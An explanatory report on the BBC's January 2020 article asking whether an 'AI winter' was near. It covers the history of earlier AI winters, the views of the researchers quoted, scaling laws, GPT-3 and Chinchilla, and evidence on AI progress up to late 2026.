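# The BBC's January 2020 report asking whether an "AI winter" was near

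## What the BBC reported and what an "AI winter" is

On 12 January 2020, BBC News published an article by Sam Shead headlined "Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?" An AI winter is a period in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence research fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. The best-known one began in the late 1980s. The 2010s went very well for the field. IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Waymo launched a small self-driving taxi service in Phoenix in 2018. Shead quoted or paraphrased eleven researchers, one of them anonymous, on whether enthusiasm for AI was about to fade.

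Shead argued that hype about AI grows when people overestimate the technology and shrinks when they reassess it. The peaks are called "AI summers" and the troughs "AI winters". He described the 2010s as "arguably the hottest AI summer on record", with big technology companies talking up what their systems could do, and saw signs that the hype "might be about to start cooling off". He opened more mildly, writing that researchers believed the industry was "about to enter a new phase".

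None of the ten researchers named in the article predicted a winter. Some felt that progress had reached a plateau, others thought the field had barely begun, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey preferred the phrase "AI autumn". Shead also reported that some researchers thought "winter" was the wrong word for what was coming. But the headline, with its colon after "Researchers", makes it look as if they had warned of a winter.

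Shead made some of the article's firmest statements himself, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans across the board rather than only at a narrow set of tasks. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about a world with machines firmly in control. Shead wrote that people had come to take such talk less and less seriously, that at the end of 2019 the smartest computers still excelled only at a "narrow" selection of tasks, and that AGI would not come "any time soon". This last forecast is hard to test because it gives no date. It also doesn't imply an AI winter, because a field can be far from human-level machines and still have plenty of money, as AI did for most of the 2010s.

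### The panel of 1984

The phrase "AI winter" was already in use in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its annual meeting on whether the AI boom would end badly. Governments and companies were spending heavily. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had begun its Strategic Computing Initiative the year before, Japan had its Fifth Generation computer project, and startups were selling expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists.

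Drew McDermott of Yale opened the session by describing a worst case for the next five years. The military programme collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", Japan's government leaves computing, every startup fails, and the big companies lose interest. Researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a name modelled on the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. He did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was likely.

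In *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), the panel transcript that McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published, Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. Schank feared that those groups would produce less than their employers hoped, that the companies' presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and that this would put government funding at risk. Popular histories often credit the panel with predicting a rather different chain reaction, in which gloom among researchers spreads to the press and then to funders, and research stops.

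John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built one of the most successful expert systems, doubted the last link. He considered mistaken expectations about what the systems could do, how much training it took to build one, how often such projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would make mistakes. He could not see why any of these would make a disappointed sponsor walk away instead of becoming better informed. Ron Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, expected a shakeout among the companies while government funding held up. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State thought there might be an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would become smaller and less fragile instead of bursting. His term is very close to the "autumn" that Sharkey would choose 36 years later.

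The panellists were about as reluctant to forecast a winter as Shead's researchers were, but within four years a good part of Drew McDermott's worst case had happened. That is some reason not to rely too heavily on the absence of such a forecast in the BBC article, since insiders who can describe a collapse in detail may still wrongly judge it unlikely. People in the field were thinking about the parallel around the time of Shead's article. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), a blog post published 18 days before it, describes much of the transcript as reading "exactly like something written 35 years into the future".

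### One winter or two

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first, in 1987, as ordinary workstations became able to do the same work for less. Lisp machines were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of American AI researchers. Symbolics, the largest maker, lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 fiscal year. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle.

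Expert systems declined more slowly. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh blames much of the decline on upkeep. The computer maker DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it also had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. Companies that had bought software to automate expertise found that they needed to hire new experts to maintain it, which few could afford. In Haigh's account, the slump that followed lasted two decades, and by 2010 writers in English were mentioning artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak of the 1980s. He adds that the slump may have been largely American and British, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

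Many accounts also count an earlier winter, from about 1974 to 1980, and trace it to a report by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. Britain's Science Research Council had helped to fund the country's leading AI department, at Edinburgh, and worried that the work was not delivering what researchers had promised. In the early 1970s it asked Lighthill, an outsider, for an assessment. He saw real gains in factory automation and in the use of computers to study the brain, but he dismissed the research meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He thought most of that research aimed at building robots and had achieved little. Bushell (2025) recounts in *Brain boxes*, a history for the Royal Society, that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report came out in 1973.

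Disappointed hopes don't fully explain the withdrawal of money. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the Council gave him a preliminary steer, although his report was taken to be independent. Edinburgh and Sussex were both pressing for expensive American computers at the time, and the Council had doubts about the cost. Haigh goes further, saying the report was commissioned to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

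Haigh's larger objection is that the first winter never happened. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), he looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what should have been the worst five years, it had about 3,500. The ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language texts through the 1970s.

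Haigh thinks it is unclear whether Lighthill had anything to do with the cuts in American funding. Congress had barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use, because of Vietnam-era concern about military influence on universities. The rule applied to other sciences too. The cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the field's keynote speeches and wrote its memoirs.

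Joining a society is easy, and membership figures don't measure how much money the big laboratories lost. Haigh allows that people at those laboratories may well have suffered, and he calls his two sources a first step. But if an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall, the 1970s fairly clearly don't qualify, because interest did not fall. There was still a severe cut in Britain, and a handful of American institutions had a harder time.

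### Three things that can cool

The dispute about the 1970s is partly about what has to decline for a period to count as an AI winter. Two months after the BBC article, AIhub (2020), a website about AI research, published a conversation among seven researchers. In it, the roboticist Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt suggested that talk of a winter could refer to overheated expectations cooling, funding falling, or a lack of progress. Steve Hanson of Rutgers replied that people usually mean funding, and that government money drying up would be the sign to take seriously.

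The three often diverge. Research can advance while funding shrinks. At DARPA, work on speech recognition went well in the same years that the agency scaled back its AI effort. In *Between the Booms*, a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a field that grew more varied in the winter years because a loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones. For example, Judea Pearl turned in the mid-1980s to rebuilding AI on statistical reasoning, and in 2011 he received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Research on neural networks, which led to the boom of the 2010s, also continued under other names, such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", as Drew McDermott had anticipated.

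The science can also stall when money is plentiful. Schank told the 1984 panel that a DARPA official had complained to him about having more research money than researchers to spend it on. He added that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard problems because the jobs were in applications.

Expectations can also cool without much change in funding. Peter van der Putten, an AI researcher at Leiden University who also worked for the software company Pegasystems, made this case to Verdict, a technology news site, in response to the BBC article. He said that as people apply a technology more widely, it becomes normal to them and some of the hype disappears, so fading hype may be a sign of success. Michael Littman of Brown University made a related point in the AIhub conversation. He was less worried than before because AI was by then in use on a large scale, which he thought protected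 it against the worst outcomes.

Still, expectations and funding are linked, most closely when there are few sponsors. In its first decades AI had almost nothing to sell and depended on a few government agencies, so one disappointed agency could do great damage. By 2020 much of the money came from companies. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University passed on a colleague's worry that companies had asked their engineers for things like self-driving cars, where they had no experience to build on, and might not keep paying long enough to see results.

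Shead defined summers and winters by hype alone, which is the first of von Stryk's meanings. Readers who know the history will probably take "AI winter" in the second sense, and this difference explains much of the gap between Shead's headline and his text. A cooling of hype after a record summer, with budgets still rising, might barely count as the start of a winter by Shead's definition, but not by Hanson's.

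### How others retold the article

Other sites picked up the story within days and mostly made it blunter. ArnoldIT's *Enterprise Search and the AI Autumn* (2020), a blog post of 13 January, took its title from Sharkey's phrase but summarized the article as "Maybe this stuff doesn't work very well?" Fudzilla's *Now is the winter of AI's discontent* (2020) followed a day later. It changed Shead's "new phase" to a "new and much quieter phase". Shead had written of signs that the hype might be about to cool, but Fudzilla wrote that it "appears that the hype is cooling off". Fudzilla also left out both the "AI autumn" and the researchers' objection to the word "winter", which it used in its own headline.

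Verdict reported that, according to the BBC, the hype could be dying down and "approaching an 'AI winter'". It then cited van der Putten, who disagreed, but didn't mention that people in the BBC article had already rejected the term.

The most careful retelling was Mind Matters' *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?* (2020), by the software architect Brendan Dixon. His answer was "Yes, and no". He expected neither a winter nor robot overlords, and he rightly added that active researchers expected neither. But on the state of the field he quoted only researchers who saw a plateau or doubted AGI, leaving out the optimists and the report's idea of an AI autumn. Dixon also ruled out anything "even close to surpassing human intelligence" with no time limit, whereas Shead had ruled it out only "any time soon".

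Three undated responses turned the BBC's question into a claim, or at least into a fear held by the researchers themselves. Tom Bewley, in *Forget Summer and Winter. AI progress is more like a boat trip*, objected to the metaphor of seasons but still began from the premise that "some researchers" were asking whether a winter was near. Bill Bennett, in *AI winter is another turn of the hype cycle*, wrote that the researchers were suggesting AI "could be about to enter a winter", and he thought they had a point. The law firm Reed Smith reproduced Shead's opening sentence, about a new phase, in a note of a few lines titled *Winter Is Coming*.

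## What the quoted researchers expected

Shead's article for the BBC gives most of its eleven researchers a sentence or two each, and they were not all answering the same question. They fall roughly into three groups. Some thought the methods of the 2010s were nearing a limit, others thought the field was sound but people expected too much of it, and two thought most of the progress was still to come. The grouping is this report's, not Shead's, and several researchers could fit more than one group.

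### Methods near their limit

Gary Marcus of New York University saw "a growing realisation that current techniques can only carry us so far" and thought the industry needed "real innovation". Verena Rieser, professor of conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University, reported "a general feeling of plateau". *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, a late 2020 column in Scientific American, offers some evidence for that feeling, citing a report in the journal Science that core progress had stalled in some areas, including product recommendation.

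Marcus (2020) gave his reasons at length in *The Next Decade in AI*, a month after the BBC article. Many of his examples came from GPT-2, an OpenAI neural network that continues a piece of text. Given a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-2 put the number of frogs at "seventeen". Given one about clothes left at the dry cleaner's, it gave their location as "at my mom's house". GPT-2 produced the right kind of answer, a number or a place, but did not correctly track the situation. Marcus thought bigger training sets had some value but would not fix this, because GPT-2 had no explicit model of the world to update as a story went on.

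He also described a much smaller network that learns to copy binary numbers. It trains only on even numbers, which all end in 0. The network then copies new even numbers correctly but turns 1111 into 1110, whereas a person would see the rule at once. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with explicit knowledge and reasoning, an approach now usually called neurosymbolic AI. Without detailed internal models, he wrote, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2".

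That prediction goes further than the evidence supports. The copying network has a simpler design than GPT-2, and the frog error came from one model of one size, so it doesn't show what a larger model would do. Marcus also had a stake that Shead didn't mention. He was founder and chief executive of Robust.AI, and the goal of his paper is "robust" AI.

Edward Grefenstette, who had moved from DeepMind to Facebook's AI research group, was worried about cost. He granted that more data and computation had brought "impressive advances", but said the approach was not "appropriate or scalable for every problem". He said systems would have to learn from less data and generalise more. Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told a conference in July 2019 that the computation behind the most advanced systems had grown tenfold a year since 2012, and that companies like his were already reaching the most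 they could afford (VentureBeat, 2019). He later told Wired that an experiment might then cost seven figures but that nobody could afford nine or ten (Knight, 2019). If costs grew tenfold a year too, they would go from seven figures to nine in two years. Unlike Marcus, who doubted that larger models would be good enough, Pesenti expected more computation to keep bringing gains, though more slowly, and worried about who would pay for it.

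The anonymous researcher said the field was entering a period of special scepticism about AGI, and that the public "believes AI is a sinister technology". Readers can't tell what interests may have influenced these comments because the researcher's employer isn't named. But at least one industry leader shared some unease about AGI. Eight days after Shead's article, Fortune (2020) reported that Pesenti hated the term, although Yann LeCun had set up Facebook's laboratory explicitly to pursue human-like intelligence.

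Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, shared much of Marcus's diagnosis, though Shead paraphrased only his views on hype. In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS a month earlier, Bengio (2019) asked whether it was enough to "just grow datasets, model sizes, computer speed". He said deep learning still needed too many examples, relied on human labels and made "stupid errors". In his terms, it had mastered "system 1", fast and intuitive thinking, but not "system 2", the slow thinking people use to plan and reason.

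Bengio did not accept Marcus's remedy, however. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reports that he rejected the word "hybrid" when an audience member applied it to his proposal. He objected that engineers have to write symbolic rules by hand and that such rules handle uncertainty badly, and he saw "a path from where we are now" that extended deep learning itself. Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, was ruder. JPT's *The Case for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* reports that he likened hybrid AI to combining electric motors with internal combustion engines.

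In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Hao (2019) tracked the words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large online archive up to November 2018. Words such as "logic" and "rule" had declined, while "data" and "network" had risen. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that a different technique tends to take over each decade and that the 2020s should be no exception, which would mean that deep learning's dominance might soon end. The archive starts only in 1993, so the counts can't confirm the pattern for earlier decades, and for the 2010s they show neural networks on the rise. Domingos's forecast therefore rests on a few past changes of technique, and the data show no sign that another had begun.

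In *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, part of The Economist's 2020 survey of AI, Cross described two kinds of limit. Practical obstacles, such as missing data, expensive computing and slow-moving organisations, delay adoption without reducing what AI could eventually do. The deeper problem was that the algorithms recognised patterns but struggled to reason or generalise. Without another breakthrough, he thought, self-driving cars "may never arrive at all" and chatbots' shallow grasp of language would limit their usefulness. Cross felt only "an autumnal breeze", however, and considered a full winter "unlikely".

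### A sound field with too much hype

Bengio told Shead that certain companies with an interest in doing so had somewhat overhyped AI's abilities in the 2010s. He had industry experience as a co-founder of Element AI, which IBM describes as a start-up factory. Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research had "the sense that AI is transitioning to a new phase". Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University and several others liked the term "AI autumn".

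Catherine Breslin, formerly of Amazon, hoped for "a more measured, realistic view" in the 2020s. Samim Winiger, formerly of Google, thought people would come to discuss separately the many things they had lumped together as "AI", and would see them as "just yet another form of 'computation'". As former employees, both had less reason than current ones to protect their companies' marketing.

Marcus supplied the best evidence for this camp in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (2019), an essay for The Gradient, an online magazine. The Economist had printed an interview with GPT-2 and called the answers "unedited", although someone had picked each one from five candidates. OpenAI had publicized a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm from 1992 worked out the moves, though many viewers thought the system had learned to solve the puzzle, and even at its best the hand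 succeeded with only 20% of fully scrambled cubes. The research was sound enough, since a neural network had learned to handle the cube, but the way people described it was the problem.

### Most of the progress still to come

Koray Kavukcuoglu, vice president of research at DeepMind, called AI "a long-term scientific research journey" and expected it to be "one of the most powerful enabling technologies ever created". He said there would be renewed efforts in the 2020s to make AI systems more general, both by building on methods that already worked and by researching new ones. Neil Lawrence, who had just left Amazon for Cambridge, thought the AI industry was still in its "wonder years".

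Both optimists had ties to DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu worked there, and Lawrence was Cambridge's first DeepMind-funded professor of machine learning. Google had paid about £400 million for the company in 2014. By one count, DeepMind had cost its parent $570 million as of 2018, and some observers feared that sum might shake confidence across the industry, according to *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 newsletter item. DeepMind had good reason to present AI as a long journey. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, and Grefenstette, who had also worked there, sounded much more cautious.

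Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), had made the best argument for optimism, though neither man gave it to Shead. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which Marcus quotes in order to dispute it, Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and that building in human knowledge tends to get in their way. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, came from closed domains, while common sense is open-ended. His reply is serious, but it shows only that Sutton's examples didn't yet include the hard cases.

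### Which forecasts could turn out wrong

Most of these remarks need to be made more specific before anyone can test them. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), asked whether respondents expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, and defined it as a fall of at least 50% from the peak in funding and job opportunities. The table turns the remarks quoted by the BBC into similar tests, with the end of the 2020s as the deadline because Shead asked about it. The tests are interpretations, and the researchers might not have accepted them.

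| Researcher | Remark | Claim that could be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Current techniques go only so far | Larger networks without explicit world models still fail simple questions like the one about the frogs |
| Rieser | A "feeling of plateau" | Describes a mood; as a forecast, scores on language tasks level off |
| Grefenstette | Complex behaviour needs less data and more generalisation | The main advances come from data-efficient methods, not from larger training runs |
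| Anonymous | More scepticism about AGI; a darker public view | Researchers' dates for AGI move later; polls turn more negative |
| Bengio | Some companies overhyped AI | None: this concerns the past |
| Hofmann | A "new phase" | Too vague: almost any change would fit |
| Sharkey | An "AI autumn" | Too vague without a threshold; one version is that funding and interest fall, but by less than half |
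| Breslin | Hopes for a more realistic view | Too vague, and a hope rather than a forecast |
| Winiger | People will stop lumping things together as "AI" | Companies and the press use the term less and name specific techniques more |
| Kavukcuoglu | Renewed efforts at general-purpose AI | Single systems handle many tasks that needed separate systems in 2019 |
| Lawrence | The "wonder years" | Too vague: it fits both rapid growth and immaturity |

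Marcus, Grefenstette, Winiger and the anonymous researcher made the firmest claims. Kavukcuoglu's claim, as he worded it, would hold even if a laboratory made efforts and failed, so the table uses success as the criterion.

### Eleven voices and a larger survey

Shead chose the researchers himself rather than drawing a sample, and his choice leaned towards Britain and the big technology companies. At least five of the ten named researchers worked in Britain, and six worked or had worked for Microsoft, Facebook, Google, DeepMind or Amazon. He described none of them as based in Asia.

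Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a much larger group at nearly the same time for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. Most of the survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, and people whose first version lacked some questions received a corrected form in March 2020. The team received 524 responses and could use 296 of them for the forecasts, about 11% of the people contacted.

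The main question was when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. Some respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and took the median of the curves' parameters. The combined curve reaches 50% in 2060. The same method gives 2058 for a similar survey from 2016, although that one defined the milestone more strictly. Respondents asked for years gave earlier dates than those asked for probabilities, so 2060 is a rough figure.

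On AGI, the BBC's researchers were probably in line with their field. The survey gives less support to the "feeling of plateau". Respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of 18 nearer milestones, including an AI-written New York Times bestseller, which they expected by 2034 instead of 2059. Their dates were earlier even though the 2019 survey required someone to achieve the milestone publicly, while the 2016 survey required only that it be feasible for a top laboratory. Statistical tests of the overall shift gave mixed results. One hint of pessimism comes from 49 people who answered in both years. Their date for machines outdoing workers at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could easily be chance.

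The absence of Asian researchers may also matter, because respondents with first degrees from Asia expected human-level machines considerably sooner than those from North America, as they had in 2016. Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that the 2019 result would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of factors they tested. These forecasts don't cover money or hype, so they can't show how many researchers expected an autumn. Most of the researchers in the AIhub conversation doubted that a winter was near, but one of them, the roboticist Sabine Hauert, said, "I guess we are a biased crowd."

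### Where the camps disagreed

The first disagreement is over how far scaling, meaning larger models with more data and computation, could go before something else became necessary. Nobody in the BBC article said that scaling would be enough on its own, and even Kavukcuoglu wanted new research alongside it. People can doubt that scaling is sufficient and still expect a lot from it. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, a large majority rejected the idea that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, yet a narrow majority thought that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI.

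The researchers also disagreed over whether disappointment would drive away money and trust. Marcus thought it might. In his essay for The Gradient, he compared hype to overfishing, because each researcher gains from exaggerating but everyone suffers once the public and investors notice. He thought driverless cars and conversational bots could arrive a year or two late without doing harm, but that the risk of a winter would grow as more deadlines slipped. Steve Hanson of Rutgers didn't expect a winter, but he told AIhub that companies were trying deep learning on so many things that some projects would fail by chance alone, and that those failures would make other work look suspect.

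The anonymous researcher thought public opinion was already becoming more negative. But venture capital investment in AI had doubled between 2017 and 2018, to $40 billion, according to figures that Scientific American took from Wired.

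## Whether the methods of 2020 had reached their limit

On 23 January 2020, eleven days after the BBC article, researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), whose measurements bear directly on whether larger models would keep improving. They trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and measured how well each model predicted the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it had not seen. Their measure of error, the loss, falls as a model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that come next.

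When only a model's size held it back, the loss followed a simple formula:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that store the vocabulary), and N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion, whose exact value depends on how the text is split into tokens. The formula applies when there is plenty of training data. With too little data, making the model larger eventually stops helping.

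Making a model ten times larger divides its loss by 10 to the power of 0.076, or about 1.19, which is a cut of 16%. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. For that step, the formula predicts a cut of about 30%, from 2.30 to 1.60. Because loss is an average of negative logarithms, the model's typical probability for the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) doubles from about 10% to about 20%.

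The formula predicted steady gains with no plateau, but each further gain would need much more computation. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate curve for computation, on which ten times the computation reduces the loss by only 11%. This agrees quite well with what Jérôme Pesenti of Facebook had said in 2019, that more computation would keep helping but nobody could go on paying for it at the same rate.

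No theory explained the formula. Kaplan and colleagues called parts of it "especially mysterious", and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the pattern as unclear. Kaplan's team also expected the trend to level off eventually, since nobody can predict language perfectly, and left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

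OpenAI tested the trend within months. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) presented GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type and nearly the same design as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia.

GPT-3 was trained on less data than the formula for model size assumes. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, a model that large needs about a trillion tokens. Their combined formula for size and data lowers the predicted improvement over GPT-2 from 30% to about 26%, if both models are trained on 300 billion tokens. Still, when Brown and colleagues plotted loss against computation, the earlier trend continued for another two orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure.

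Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead tested GPT-3 by putting a few worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt, followed by a new question. GPT-3 then continued the text, with no change to its parameters. This is called "few-shot" learning.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison |
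|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% for the previous best system |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 71.2% | 68.0% for a system that could look up documents |
| Two-digit addition | 100% | About half right for a 13-billion-parameter version |
| Four-digit addition | About 25% | Under 10% for the same smaller version |
| SuperGLUE: eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 for the best system with task-specific training |
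| WiC: is a word used in the same sense twice? | 49.4% | 50% by guessing |

The LAMBADA result comes closest here to directly testing the "feeling of plateau". Other researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size gained only 1.5 percentage points on this test, and had argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 gained 8 points with no examples in the prompt and 18 with them. Some of the larger gain came from the examples, which showed that the answer had to be a single word, but small models did worse when given examples.

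GPT-3 also gave some support to Koray Kavukcuoglu's hope for more general systems. A single model attempted more than two dozen sets of tasks without separate training for any of them, and it sometimes matched systems built for just one of those tasks. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a record of a discussion among researchers, notes that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

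GPT-3 failed in the kinds of ways that Gary Marcus had described. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, it could not reverse the letters of a word, and its longer texts sometimes contradicted themselves. Marcus's puzzle about frogs on a log requires working out six minus two plus three. GPT-3 correctly answered only 21.3% of arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, although some were harder than the puzzle because they included multiplication. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data. Brown and colleagues rescored the model without the suspect questions and found little change on most tests.

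The public mostly noticed all this in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3 that the company had trained further with human feedback.

### Less data or more?

Edward Grefenstette had told the BBC that systems would have to learn from less data and generalise more. GPT-3 is evidence both for and against that claim. It could pick up a new task from a handful of examples, which is much the sort of generalising he wanted, but only after training on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a young American child hears about 6 million words a year, so GPT-3 was trained on as many words as such a child would hear in some 35,000 years. Brown and colleagues themselves listed this need for data as a limitation.

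Kaplan and colleagues had thought the need for data would grow slowly. They found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given loss, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, interpreted this work as advising a developer with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In the two years after Kaplan's paper, developers followed this approach for most of the largest models, training them on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

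Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that the advice was wrong. They modelled the loss as a sum of three parts:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The next term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the last term shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. For a fixed amount of computation, a larger N means a smaller D. As computation increased, the best results came from increasing both at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should grow a little more than threefold.

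The two teams disagreed partly because of how they set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, which developers lower as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, so a model measured partway through a long run had a higher loss than it would have had if the schedule had ended there. This made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the later study.

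Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took as much computation to train as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and it beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3 would have needed 3.5 trillion training tokens, almost twelve times as many as it had.

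Chinchilla counts against the idea that the field had reached a plateau, because the same computation and the same general method produced a much better model once researchers corrected the ratio of model size to training data. It also counts against Grefenstette's remark, if he meant that the main advances of the decade would come from using less data. Developers went on to use even more. Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. His remark held up well, though, as a complaint about how inefficiently these systems learn.

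### How far the systems had come by late 2026

Shead had written that the smartest computers excelled only at a "narrow" selection of tasks. The evaluation group METR has a relevant measure, the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then work out the length of task that a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

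The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

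The word "narrow" still partly describes AI models. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

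Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a sharper objection using data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. His METR figures are extrapolations from another index rather than METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios may not mean much, but a large gap between tests and everyday work is still plausible. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew between June and October, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so the gap isn't evidence of a plateau.

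### Marcus's reply

Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Lovely (2026) points out in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* that GPT-4 came out a year later. Another round of reports about a slowdown followed in late 2024. In *How to Rethink A.I.*, a 2025 essay in The New York Times, Marcus conceded that "scaling worked for a while", but thought it had begun to fail over the previous year. A commentary in Fortune (2025) similarly traces the first signs of a limit to remarks by industry figures in November 2024.

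In a post on 9 May 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote that people had misremembered his essay. He said it had argued that scaling up language models alone would not lead to AGI and that developers would have to add symbolic tools, and that it had never been about AI's upper limits. He thought developers had since added such tools in systems like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which he called "neurosymbolic hybrids that leverage symbolic tools like code interpreters and harnesses". A harness is the ordinary software around a model that passes it files, runs its commands and returns the results. Asked about the frogs, a model with a code interpreter can write "6 − 2 + 3" as a line of code, and the interpreter will return 7 every time. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* describes him arguing on stage that the big companies quietly adopted such methods while still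 saying in public that scaling would be enough.

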